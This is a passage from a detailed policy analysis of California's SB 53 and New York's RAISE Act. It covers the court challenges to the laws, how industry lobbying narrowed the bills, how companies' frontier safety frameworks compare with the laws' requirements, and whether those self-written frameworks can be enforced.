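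According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges objected to the risk reports because companies would have to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and make value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject. The decision is preliminary. Judge Bennett, who dissented in part, would have blocked the emissions reports too, and the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) says the disagreement could lead a larger panel of the court or the Supreme Court to review the case.

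The case about AI is going better for California. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013, the state's AI training data law, while xAI's suit continues. He held that the summaries the law requires were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare models. But he declined to use the lenient Zauderer test, and said that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later. xAI also claimed that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, but PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the company hadn't identified those secrets precisely enough. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and has not yet ruled. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI.

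These cases suggest that some parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act are easier to defend in court than others. A developer's published framework describes its own policies, which *X Corp.* seems to allow states to require, although here the state picks the ten topics. The summaries of risk assessments are more open to challenge. A developer that reports that its model answered 30% of the questions in a virology test is stating a fact about its own product, much as it would when reporting its own emissions. But if it concludes that the model therefore poses no catastrophic risk, it is predicting what strangers might do with the model, which is closer to the climate-risk reports.

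The states have a decent answer even on this point. The developer designs the assessment under its own framework and summarises its own conclusion, and neither law stops it from concluding that the risk is small. The cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate, by contrast, required companies to state the government's conclusion, and courts struck them down because scientists disagreed about the risk. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which introduces a brief supporting AB 2013, also defends disclosure on free-speech grounds, arguing that developers control the information about how their systems work and that the public needs it to make decisions as consumers and citizens.

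Other parts of the two laws are further from the speech that courts have protected. Incident reports and summaries of internal use go to state offices and stay out of public records. Developers may also redact trade secrets from what they publish. AB 2013 has no such exception, so a claim like xAI's would be weaker against these two laws.

A court victory might not give the companies what they want. In the climate case, the judges said California could have reduced emissions by regulating them directly instead of compelling speech. If a court struck down SB 53's publication duties on the same reasoning, California could respond by telling developers which safety tests to run. New York's law might also survive a ruling against California's, because the Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind federal courts in New York.

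## How much the companies shaped the text

Both laws began as stricter bills, and some of the companies they cover fought those bills. Comparing the drafts is a good way to test the claim that the companies got the law they wanted. The drafts make it easy to see what each legislature took out, but it is much harder to learn who asked for the cuts, because lawmakers negotiate much of a bill in private.

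### The bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 1047, which Senator Wiener wrote in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. As staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised it, the bill would have required far more than SB 53 does. Before training a model, a developer would have needed safety protocols, defences against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model caused death, injury or damage to property, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

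In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it would support the bill only if the legislature amended it. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", which would have let the state sue a company over an inadequate safety plan before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices, so officials might require the wrong ones. When Anthropic first applied its own policy to a product launch, it found many ambiguities in it.

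Anthropic proposed letting companies write their own safety plans. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only against a company that failed to publish or implement its plan, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. In exchange, a company would share legal liability for a catastrophe if a defect in its plan had contributed to it, even if someone else had misused the model.

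The legislature accepted part of this in August. It dropped the Frontier Model Division, which would have written guidance for developers, and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and what Anthropic had wanted, and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In that letter, Anthropic (2024) still objected to parts of the audit rules, the short deadlines for reporting incidents and the breadth of the whistleblower protections.

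The evidence of Anthropic's influence is unusually good because the company put its requests in writing, the legislature adopted many of them, and both Anthropic and the bill's author acknowledged this.

OpenAI's letter (2024) opposed the bill outright, arguing that weapons risks are a matter of national security and that federal agencies have the expertise to manage them. It suggested that states deal with problems such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. The letter proposed no changes to the bill's wording that could be compared with later drafts. Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta warned that the bill would make California an unfavourable place to develop AI, according to ThePrint.

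Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after what the San Francisco Public Press describes as intense pressure from 165 opponents on the industry's side. In his veto message, he gave other reasons. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and he wanted rules based on stronger evidence.

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom appointed a group of experts, who answered his demand for evidence. But SB 53, which he signed a year after the veto, also puts its main duties on developers of the largest models, and only on those with more than $500 million in revenue. His objection that SB 1047 overlooked smaller models therefore explains little about the law he accepted. SB 53 requires no audits, does not ban the release of dangerous models and creates no new liability. The companies' opposition fits this outcome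 better than his stated objection does, though this doesn't prove that their opposition caused the veto.

### SB 53 grows stronger, then weaker

Wiener's next bill began as a measure to protect whistleblowers and plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. In July 2025, after the experts had reported, he added requirements for safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reports. He did not revive the liability clause, and he ended a social media post about the changes with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

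On 16 July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the bill tougher. According to its staff's analysis for the hearing (2025), each developer would need a yearly independent audit of whether it had followed its own protocol, starting in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The committee also required developers to set capability thresholds and to disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency.

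Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee approved the bill despite renewed objections from the technology industry. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained that companies would define their own protocols, publish them, "and then they will have to follow them". The legislators knew that companies would write the content, and relied on the audit as their safeguard.

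The audits were gone by 5 September. An analysis for the full Assembly by the California Legislature (2025) listed 13 recent amendments, almost all of which narrowed the bill. The most important were these:

| | Bill in July 2025 | Law as enacted | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None | Not known |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Not known; trade groups called even $1 million excessive |
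| Unauthorised access to model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury | Not known |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable only if it causes death or injury | Not known |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees in safety roles | AI companies, according to one of the bill's sponsors |
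| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to Cal OES | Not known; trade groups worried about secrecy and security |
| Public safety documents | Specific detail | General descriptions and summaries | The technology industry, in part |
| Revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million | Not known; trade groups disliked any test based on company size |

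Some smaller edits to the definitions also narrowed the law. In the July bill, a catastrophic risk could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but in the enacted law it must arise from a "single incident". The July wording could have covered one long-running fraud against thousands of people, but a company can now argue that such a fraud is thousands of separate incidents, each far too small to count. The July bill also covered a model that assisted in a cyberattack, while the law covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

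Later amendments also deleted a rule for developers that released a model despite a catastrophic risk. The July version would have required them to publish their reasons and disclose any limits they had put on what outside testers could say about the model.

A few changes made the bill stronger. The threshold for a catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Smaller frontier developers, which the July bill would not have covered, had to publish a basic transparency report. Staff described the July bill as imposing a duty to "write, implement" and publish a protocol, and by September the bill had added a duty to "comply with" it. This last change was the most important, because the case for calling SB 53 real regulation depends on it.

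### Who asked for the September changes?

Committee staff wrote that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns", but they did not say which opponents prompted which changes.

At the hearing on 11 September, Wiener said he had worked intensively with stakeholders, including Newsom's administration. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group and one of the bill's sponsors (outside organisations that promote a bill), said the final amendments resulted from negotiations with both stakeholders and the administration, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

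The administration's part in the talks makes the companies' influence harder to measure. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill and could veto this one. Wiener may have made a concession because the companies or the governor's staff asked for it, or because he guessed what the governor would sign. The companies were also lobbying the governor, so these explanations overlap.

Billen also said that the amendments brought the bill closer to the recommendations of Newsom's experts. This is plausible for the new duties on smaller developers, but it cannot explain several of the cuts. The experts had emphasised independent evaluation, but the amendments removed the audits. They had recommended protecting contractors as well as employees, but the amendments removed the protection for contractors. They had warned against using company size to decide which companies to cover, but the amendments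 raised the revenue threshold fivefold.

The best evidence that companies influenced a specific change concerns whistleblower protections. Sunny Gandhi, also of Encode, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing trade secrets or causing bad publicity. Gandhi had no obvious reason to exaggerate, because he was defending the compromise, but he did not name the companies. The cut to these protections was substantial because it left out the contractors developers hire to probe their models for weaknesses, who are often among the first to see a problem.

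SB 53 protects employees who report a danger before it causes harm, so the Public Press goes too far when it says the law doesn't. For example, the law protects a tester who reports that a model can help make a biological weapon, even if no one has made one.

Its attempt to trace the other changes was less successful. Wiener told the paper that he couldn't recall the details, and his office would not name the organisations involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that companies and groups had sent to other committees, but withheld any direct communications with Wiener and his staff. A spokesman said that Wiener had talked with TechNet, a trade group, and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance", which could mean anything from correcting a definition to drafting a clause.

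Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that lawmakers replaced a requirement for more detailed public disclosures partly at the technology industry's request. In a joint letter, TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce thanked Wiener for reducing the level of detail, which supports the report.

### Who supported the final bill

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the amendments, and KQED reports that it was the first large AI company to do so. In its letter, Anthropic argued that without the law, competition could lead developers to cut back their own safety programmes. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and labour unions, the University of California and many AI safety groups also backed it.

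The three trade groups still opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. They wanted 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, more flexible deadlines for incident reports, and no special whistleblower rules for AI. They also wanted the bill to state clearly that a developer isn't responsible for a model after an unaffiliated company has substantially modified it. They got none of these changes, and the bill passed the Assembly 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

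The trade groups objected to basing the law on revenue, which suggests that industry didn't want every exemption it could get. They argued that a small company could build a dangerous model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown, and that the law should depend on the model's risk. Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million relieved companies between those figures of the duties they would have shared with Google, but it didn't help the biggest developers.

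Meta's own position in 2025 is hard to establish. Meta, Google and Amazon belonged to trade groups that opposed SB 53, but a trade group's position isn't always that of each member. At the September hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener why the large platforms had taken no position of their own. He replied that he couldn't speak for them.

### Did OpenAI oppose SB 53?

OpenAI now claims to support SB 53, and in August 2026 it asked California to add monitoring of models during training and stronger security rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez, who reported that request, also writes that OpenAI lobbied against the law in 2025. Gizmodo says OpenAI signalled opposition to California's plans without naming the bill.

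The main evidence is a letter that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, sent to Newsom on 11 August 2025. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat a frontier developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. He did not name SB 53 or ask for a veto, but he referred to the requirements "being contemplated in California" while SB 53 was before the legislature.

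OpenAI could have benefited from either option. It had announced the week before that it would sign the European code, and it had already committed to working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests models for national security risks. If California had agreed, the attorney general could not have enforced SB 53 against OpenAI for releasing a model without a test that its own framework promised. OpenAI's agreement with CAISI would have counted as compliance, even if the agreement did not mention that test.

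Nathan Calvin of Encode alleged that OpenAI was trying to "gut" the bill, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2025) reports his argument more cautiously, saying the provision could have exempted OpenAI and other major developers from key requirements. That claim seems right for the federal option, since a testing agreement need not include anything like a framework or a duty to report incidents. It is less fair to the European option, because the code calls for a framework. OpenAI would still have had real duties under the code, but California couldn't have enforced them.

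OpenAI presented the idea as a way to avoid duplication. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that state-by-state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. The concern is reasonable, but California could have met it by accepting a single document for both governments, and Lehane asked for much more. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not formally oppose SB 53, but it asked for a change that would have made most of the new law irrelevant to the company.

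California refused. The closest provision in the enacted law lets Cal OES accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, but the other duties still apply.

Calvin also accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate SB 53's supporters, because it used its lawsuit with Elon Musk to demand Calvin's communications about the bill. The demand doesn't appear to have changed the bill's text.

### New York copies California

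The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 kept one of the strongest ideas in SB 1047, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Breaking its safety rules carried penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill also protected employees and contractors who reported dangers, with a separate penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation of those protections.

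The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put millions of dollars into Leading the Future, a political committee that wanted to weaken the RAISE Act. According to the Public Press, the committee and OpenAI both lobbied Governor Hochul to bring the bill into line with SB 53. Hochul then sent legislators a draft that replaced the whole bill with language "taken nearly verbatim" from SB 53, according to a City & State report cited in the same article.

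OpenAI had spent the previous summer seeking a way around California's requirements, but by the end of the year it was asking New York to adopt them. By then it had to obey SB 53 anyway, so a New York law with the same duties would have added little to its obligations, whereas a ban on unreasonably risky releases could have kept a product off the market.

The companies' influence is easier to trace in New York than in California. Their request is known, the governor's draft followed it, and much of the final wording matches the text they preferred. Hochul may have had her own reasons to want uniform rules, as she said when she signed the law, so the lobbying may not have been decisive.

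The lobbyists did not get everything. The bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, resisted copying California's law in full. The 72-hour deadline for incident reports survived, and the amendment the legislature passed in March 2026 also requires registration and gives DIGIT its power to make rules. But the Public Press is too generous in crediting the sponsors with preserving the bill's stronger provisions on accountability and liability, because the bill lost its ban on unreasonably risky releases and its maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. California had cut its own penalties by the same proportion.

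The whistleblower provisions were also removed from the RAISE Act, but this may matter less than it seems because New York's existing law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. They don't have to work in a safety role, so an ordinary engineer may be better protected in New York than under SB 53. It is less clear whether the law covers contractors.

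### Anthropic's proposal a year later

SB 53 resembles what Anthropic asked for in July 2024 more than it resembles SB 1047 as Wiener first wrote it. Several of the company's requests appear in the enacted law:

- developers decide what their frameworks contain;
- the state created no new agency to set safety standards;
- developers have 15 days to report an incident, where SB 1047 had allowed 72 hours;
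- developers may redact what they publish, but must keep a full copy for five years;
- the whistleblower rules leave out contractors;
- the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

Anthropic probably had more influence on SB 53 than any other developer. It made detailed written requests, helped with the drafting and endorsed the result. But the similarities above don't show that it was responsible for each clause. Other companies had the same interests, and Newsom's experts also favoured starting with transparency. The federal exemption and the removal of contractors came in September 2025, after more than a year of negotiation with many groups.

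Anthropic had offered to accept liability if its own inadequate plan contributed to a catastrophe, in return for the freedom to write that plan, but SB 53 gives developers the freedom without the new liability. Amodei told Newsom in August 2024 that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices", with only public disapproval to deter them, and he called for stronger incentives. SB 53 gives developers a legal duty to follow their own plans, which is a stronger incentive than disapproval, but it does nothing about a plan that is weak from the start.

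Ordinary lawsuits may fill part of the gap. Transformer points out that judges and juries could later use published frameworks to decide what reasonable care requires. If most developers test for biological weapons risks and one doesn't, people harmed as a result could point to the others' testing. Other companies' frameworks would then serve as a kind of minimum standard, but only after someone had been harmed.

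Anthropic in California and OpenAI in New York therefore got roughly the law they wanted. OpenAI did not get what it wanted in California, where the state rejected its main request, and there is too little evidence to say much about Meta. Companies pressed for narrower whistleblower rules, and the technology industry had some part in making disclosures less detailed. Companies were probably also responsible for the removal of the audits, the smaller penalty and the narrower incident reports, but this is unproven because the only direct evidence is the staff's remark about "opposition concerns".

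## Whether the laws ask for more than companies already did

Both bills lost their most demanding provisions before they became law, so the final text was likely to resemble what companies already did. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS of state bills with foreign rules and company policies up to June 2026, similarly concludes that the strictest state proposals failed and the ones that passed "mirror industrial practice". That is mostly true of the documents companies must publish, but much less true of what they must send to the state.

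### Practice before SB 53

By the summer of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all published safety frameworks. Google had released version 2.0 of its framework in February, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dated from April, and Anthropic had updated its policy in May. Meta had a Frontier AI Framework, and xAI had a draft, which it replaced with a final version in August.

Most of these companies also published a system card or model card with a new model, though the depth varied, even between models from the same company. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one, although the company had promised in its framework to share test results. If Grok 4 took more than 10^26 operations to train, that release would now violate SB 53.

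Companies' frameworks covered internal use unevenly. Eight of the twelve that METR compared had terms for halting development, and such terms can matter long before a release. Anthropic's security rules protected the weights of both released and unreleased models. Google expanded its oversight of internal deployments in version 3.0 of its framework, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, but it published that version on 22 September 2025, just before Newsom signed SB 53.

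None of the five companies is known to have regularly reported safety incidents to a government.

| Mid-2025 | Published framework | Report with new models | Framework covers internal use | Regular incident reports to a government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | In part | None known |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | In part | None known |
| Google | Yes | Yes | In part | None known |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Unclear | None known |
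| xAI | Draft, then final in August | Not for Grok 4 | Unclear | None known |

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, judged that Anthropic and xAI had substantially implemented their published safety frameworks and that OpenAI was still implementing its own. It could not tell how far Google and Meta had implemented theirs. The ratings for Anthropic and xAI relied on the companies' own answers to a survey, and xAI's rating is hard to reconcile with the missing model card.

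Set against this record, the duties in the two laws sort as follows:

| Duty | Practice in mid-2025 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | All five had one, xAI's only in draft until August | Already common |
| Publish a report with each new model | Most did | Already common |
| Summarise risk assessments and results in that report | Depth varied a good deal | Done by some |
| Cover internal use in the framework | Partial coverage | Done by some |
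| Publish changes to the framework with reasons | Anthropic kept a public change log | Done by some |
| Run an anonymous channel for employees' concerns (California) | Anthropic had one | Done by some |
| Follow the framework or face a penalty | Companies could depart from it without a fine | New |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | None known | New |
| Report critical safety incidents by a deadline | None known | New |
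| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance | Only general law applied | New as a specific duty |
| Let safety staff sue over retaliation (California) | Only general employment law applied | New |
| Register and pay fees (New York) | None | New |

Companies already commonly published most of what the laws require them to publish. Most of the new duties are owed to the state or to employees, and the public will never see what companies file under them. So the claim that the laws only restate existing practice best fits the published documents, which are the part most commentators discussed.

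SB 53 may not have bound all five companies at first. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) wrote in October that outside analysts thought only a few models had passed 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Carnegie expected other major developers to follow soon.

### What the companies published for SB 53

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) identified Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail its plans under the law. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass harm, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and explains how Anthropic protects its model weights and responds to incidents.

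Anthropic confirmed that it would keep two documents. The new framework is for complying with SB 53 and other regulation, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go beyond the law or differ from it. The new framework seems to be the less detailed of the two, since Stelling and colleagues could have graded either and chose the May 2025 version of the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. Anthropic has also kept revising the voluntary policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists five new versions since SB 53 took effect, from 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4.

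OpenAI did not do something similar until 28 May 2026, when it announced a Frontier Governance Framework that applies "relevant parts" of its Preparedness Framework to its legal obligations (OpenAI, 2026). It is unclear which document OpenAI treated as its statutory framework in the first five months of the year. The Preparedness Framework was public throughout and may have qualified.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a 20-page document meant to satisfy both SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. It goes beyond California's requirements by covering harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and is probably included because of the European code. But it is narrower than OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, in that it applies only to models that meet legal definitions, which depend partly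 on computing power.

OpenAI's document may treat internal use more narrowly than SB 53 requires. OpenAI says the document covers models it uses internally "in some cases", for the risk that they evade oversight. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk from internal use in general, which includes evading oversight but also, for example, an employee using an unreleased model to plan a biological attack.

xAI relabelled what it had. On 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect, xAI (2025) issued a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework that declares its own compliance with SB 53 and copies the law's definition of catastrophic risk into a footnote. Much of the substance was old. The two numerical limits, on restricted biology and chemistry questions and on dishonest answers, are the ones that METR had already reported. The safeguards are safety training, standing instructions to the model,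 and filters on what goes in and comes out. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Treatment* (2025) had listed the same ones a month earlier, from xAI's previous Risk Management Framework.

Google seems to have kept a single document. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, updates a policy first published in 2024. The change log doesn't mention SB 53, although Google lists Anthropic's post about the law among the documents that informed the framework. The update added a lower tier of "tracked" capability levels, stronger security for several kinds of risk, a fuller account of how Google assesses risk, and a section on governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's analysis, describes the update as an improvement but calls the three-sentence governance section thin.

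There is less evidence about Meta. The Future of Life Institute includes it among the companies that had published and updated fuller frameworks by July 2026, but that doesn't show whether Meta wrote anything specifically for SB 53. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA also had voluntary frameworks in 2025 and earn far more than $500 million a year, but SB 53 covers them only if they have trained a frontier model or started to. It is unclear whether any of them has published a framework under SB 53.

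So none of the five leading developers published its first framework because of SB 53. The law could still lead other companies to publish one. Stelling and colleagues note that the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework. Alibaba's revenue is far above the law's threshold and SB 53 has no geographic limit, so it would need a framework as soon as it began training a frontier model. DeepSeek was further from being covered, because its latest models in October 2025 were below the computing threshold.

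The updates are also weak evidence that SB 53 changed what companies wrote. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, when hardly any of these practices were legal requirements. METR's guide to SB 53 and the European code finds that both cover catastrophic risks, so a company that signed the code might have rewritten its framework to comply with it and then used the same framework for SB 53. Meta did not sign the code, so its 2026 framework would be a cleaner test of SB 53's effect, if more were known about it.

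### How good the frameworks are

The most thorough grading of the voluntary frameworks is a December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

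One criterion is whether a company defines the most risk it will accept, such as a number of deaths from biological weapons or an amount of financial losses from cyberattacks. A framework scores 0% if it omits this, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 25% if it addresses it in part, with few details. Only an exemplary treatment gets full marks. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

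Overall scores ran from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, the Emirati company G42 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. These figures look worse than they are, because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard that no AI company had been trying to meet. Their more useful figure is 54%, three times the median, which a company would score if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had on each criterion.

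The same weaknesses appeared almost everywhere:

- No company scored above 10% on having a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified.
- Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.
- Measures against loss of control were often research plans, with little that a company could put in place today.
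- Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.
- Several companies judged their own risk relative to their competitors', so standards could slip across the whole industry without anyone breaking a promise.

The scores measure companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careless company with a well-written framework can score above a careful one that publishes little. The ranking also depends on the method. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

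A later assessment, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reports that the five leading American developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. It also says that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who decides. It praises Anthropic's framework for being comparatively detailed and committing the company to third-party audits. The institute and SaferAI used different criteria, so comparing their results can't show how much the frameworks improved. Measuring that would require grading the 2026 documents on SaferAI's 65 criteria.

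The 2026 documents allow a rough check on the common weaknesses. OpenAI now says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This is an improvement on paper, but its framework doesn't include the estimates. OpenAI still calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" and says it "may" ask outside experts for help. Google says it continues to look for risks outside its current categories but describes no procedure for finding them.

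When Google decides whether to release a model that could be misused, it may also still consider similar models that other companies have already made public. If those models are just as capable and have few safeguards, Google considers the added risk from its own release likely to be low. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

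### Why a weak framework can satisfy the law

SaferAI grades a framework on its detail, firm wording and use of practices that older industries have tested, while an attorney general would check whether it complies with the law. Several of the criteria on which companies did worst are not among SB 53's ten topics. The law doesn't require a company to state the most risk it will accept, search for unknown dangers, appoint an executive for risk or set up an internal audit, so a company could score zero on all of these and still cover every topic.

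Where the criteria and the law's topics overlap, a passage with little detail may be enough to comply. A framework that scored 25% on each of the 65 criteria, the mark for partial treatment with few details, would have ranked third out of twelve, just ahead of G42. It would also cover each of the ten topics to some extent, which is close to all that the text of California's law requires.

xAI's framework is a good test of how little is enough. The version that Stelling and colleagues graded scored 5% on treating risks, the lowest of the twelve, and the statutory version kept much of its approach. It does address many of the topics. xAI names the national and international standards it consults, sets limits for release, lists safeguards, describes how it protects its weights, and says that outside firms have tested its models' hacking ability. On internal use, it offers to measure how much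 of its own code its models write, which is a sign of how far the company relies on them but not an assessment of catastrophic risk.

The limits are the part of xAI's framework most open to challenge. SB 53 calls for thresholds that identify whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. xAI's main limit, that a model answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions, measures how reliably the model refuses, not what it knows. A model that could explain how to make a dangerous pathogen but refused 96% of the time would pass. xAI also tests what its models know, including about practical virology, but sets no limit on the results. For cyberattacks it sets no limit and relies on training the model to refuse, because its models were less capable than a human professional in outside tests.

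An attorney general could therefore argue that xAI has no real capability thresholds. xAI could reply that the law lets developers choose their own thresholds and that its risk assessments use the knowledge tests. That argument is somewhat persuasive, but xAI's claim that it complies is still only its own opinion.

New York's demand for detail could be harder to meet from January 2027. Google's three sentences on governance mention legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating problems, but they don't name an officer or committee or explain who can stop a release. They probably satisfy California's law but would be a poor answer to New York's. DIGIT could make rules on how much detail it expects.

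## Whether a company can be held to a framework it writes itself

Even a framework that barely covers SB 53's ten topics binds the company that wrote it. The state can seek a penalty when a large frontier developer breaks its own framework, without showing that anyone was hurt or that the framework was adequate. The value of this duty depends on whether the state could prove a breach in court and how easily a company could change a promise before breaking it.

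### What the attorney general must prove

SB 53 penalizes a large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The law doesn't explain what counts as a failure, and Stelling and colleagues call the question legally unclear. To win a case, the attorney general would probably have to prove that:

- the company was a large frontier developer, and the model was a frontier model;
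- the document at issue was the company's statutory framework, in the version then in force;
- the framework committed the company to do something in the situation that arose;
- the company didn't do it.

The attorney general wouldn't have to prove intent. A company has broken its framework whether it forgot a promised test or skipped it to save time, though a court might treat forgetting as less severe when setting the penalty.

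Most disputes would probably be about what the framework committed the company to do. In contract cases, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, and an attorney general could ask a court to read a framework the same way. The text of SB 53 in AGORA also calls for a liberal reading of the act to achieve its purposes, but that instruction applies to the act, not to a company's framework. A developer could also argue that it shouldn't be penalized for breaking a rule nobody could have identified in advance.

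### A vague promise and a precise one

Suppose a developer is worried about models that are good at hacking and that its own staff will use. It could write either of these commitments:

- **Vague:** "Where appropriate, we will consider additional safeguards before making significant internal use of models with advanced cyber capabilities."
- **Precise:** "Before more than 100 employees use a new frontier model, we will run our 15 hacking scenarios on a version that does not refuse. If it completes 10 or more, we will stay at 100 users until a monitor that can block the model's actions covers every session and the safety officer has signed a report confirming this."

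Suppose a model completes 12 of the 15 scenarios, and the next day the company gives it to 3,000 employees with no new safeguards.

| | Vague commitment | Precise commitment |
|---|---|---|
| What the company owed | Some thought about safeguards, if it judged that appropriate | No more than 100 users until the monitor and report were ready |
| Evidence that would show a breach | Proof that nobody considered the matter | The test score, the number of users, and the missing monitor or report |
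| Likely defence | "We considered it and decided against it" | A dispute about the figures |
| Could the state enforce it? | Almost never | Yes |

An email recording a five-minute discussion would probably satisfy the vague commitment. Without such an email, the company could still argue that its use of the model wasn't "significant" or that no safeguards were "appropriate".

A precise commitment can still be undemanding. The company could have set the limit at 15 out of 15 scenarios, and the state could then have enforced a promise that hardly ever applied.

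Real frameworks contain both kinds of commitment. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to implementing "appropriate safety mitigations", and it uses a "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. It would be hard to prove that the company had broken either commitment. But OpenAI also writes that it documents why a model's risks are acceptable, and that the models the framework covers go through a set of evaluations before deployment. If it released a covered model without that documentation, the state would have a fairly simple case. A court could decide that case without judging whether the risk was acceptable, so the duty to comply is better at making a company follow its procedures than at making it judge risks correctly.

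### What good faith excuses

In September 2025, legislators added an exception to SB 53 for reasonable statements made in good faith, and California Assembly staff listed it among the amendments that narrowed the bill. The exception applies only to the ban on false or misleading statements, not to the duty to comply with the framework.

If a developer honestly and reasonably misreads its own framework, skips a required test, and announces that it has complied, the announcement isn't a violation, but skipping the test still is. This exception may matter less in practice than it seems, because a misreading is most likely to be reasonable when the wording is unclear, and then the company has a good chance of persuading the court that it never promised the test.

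### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

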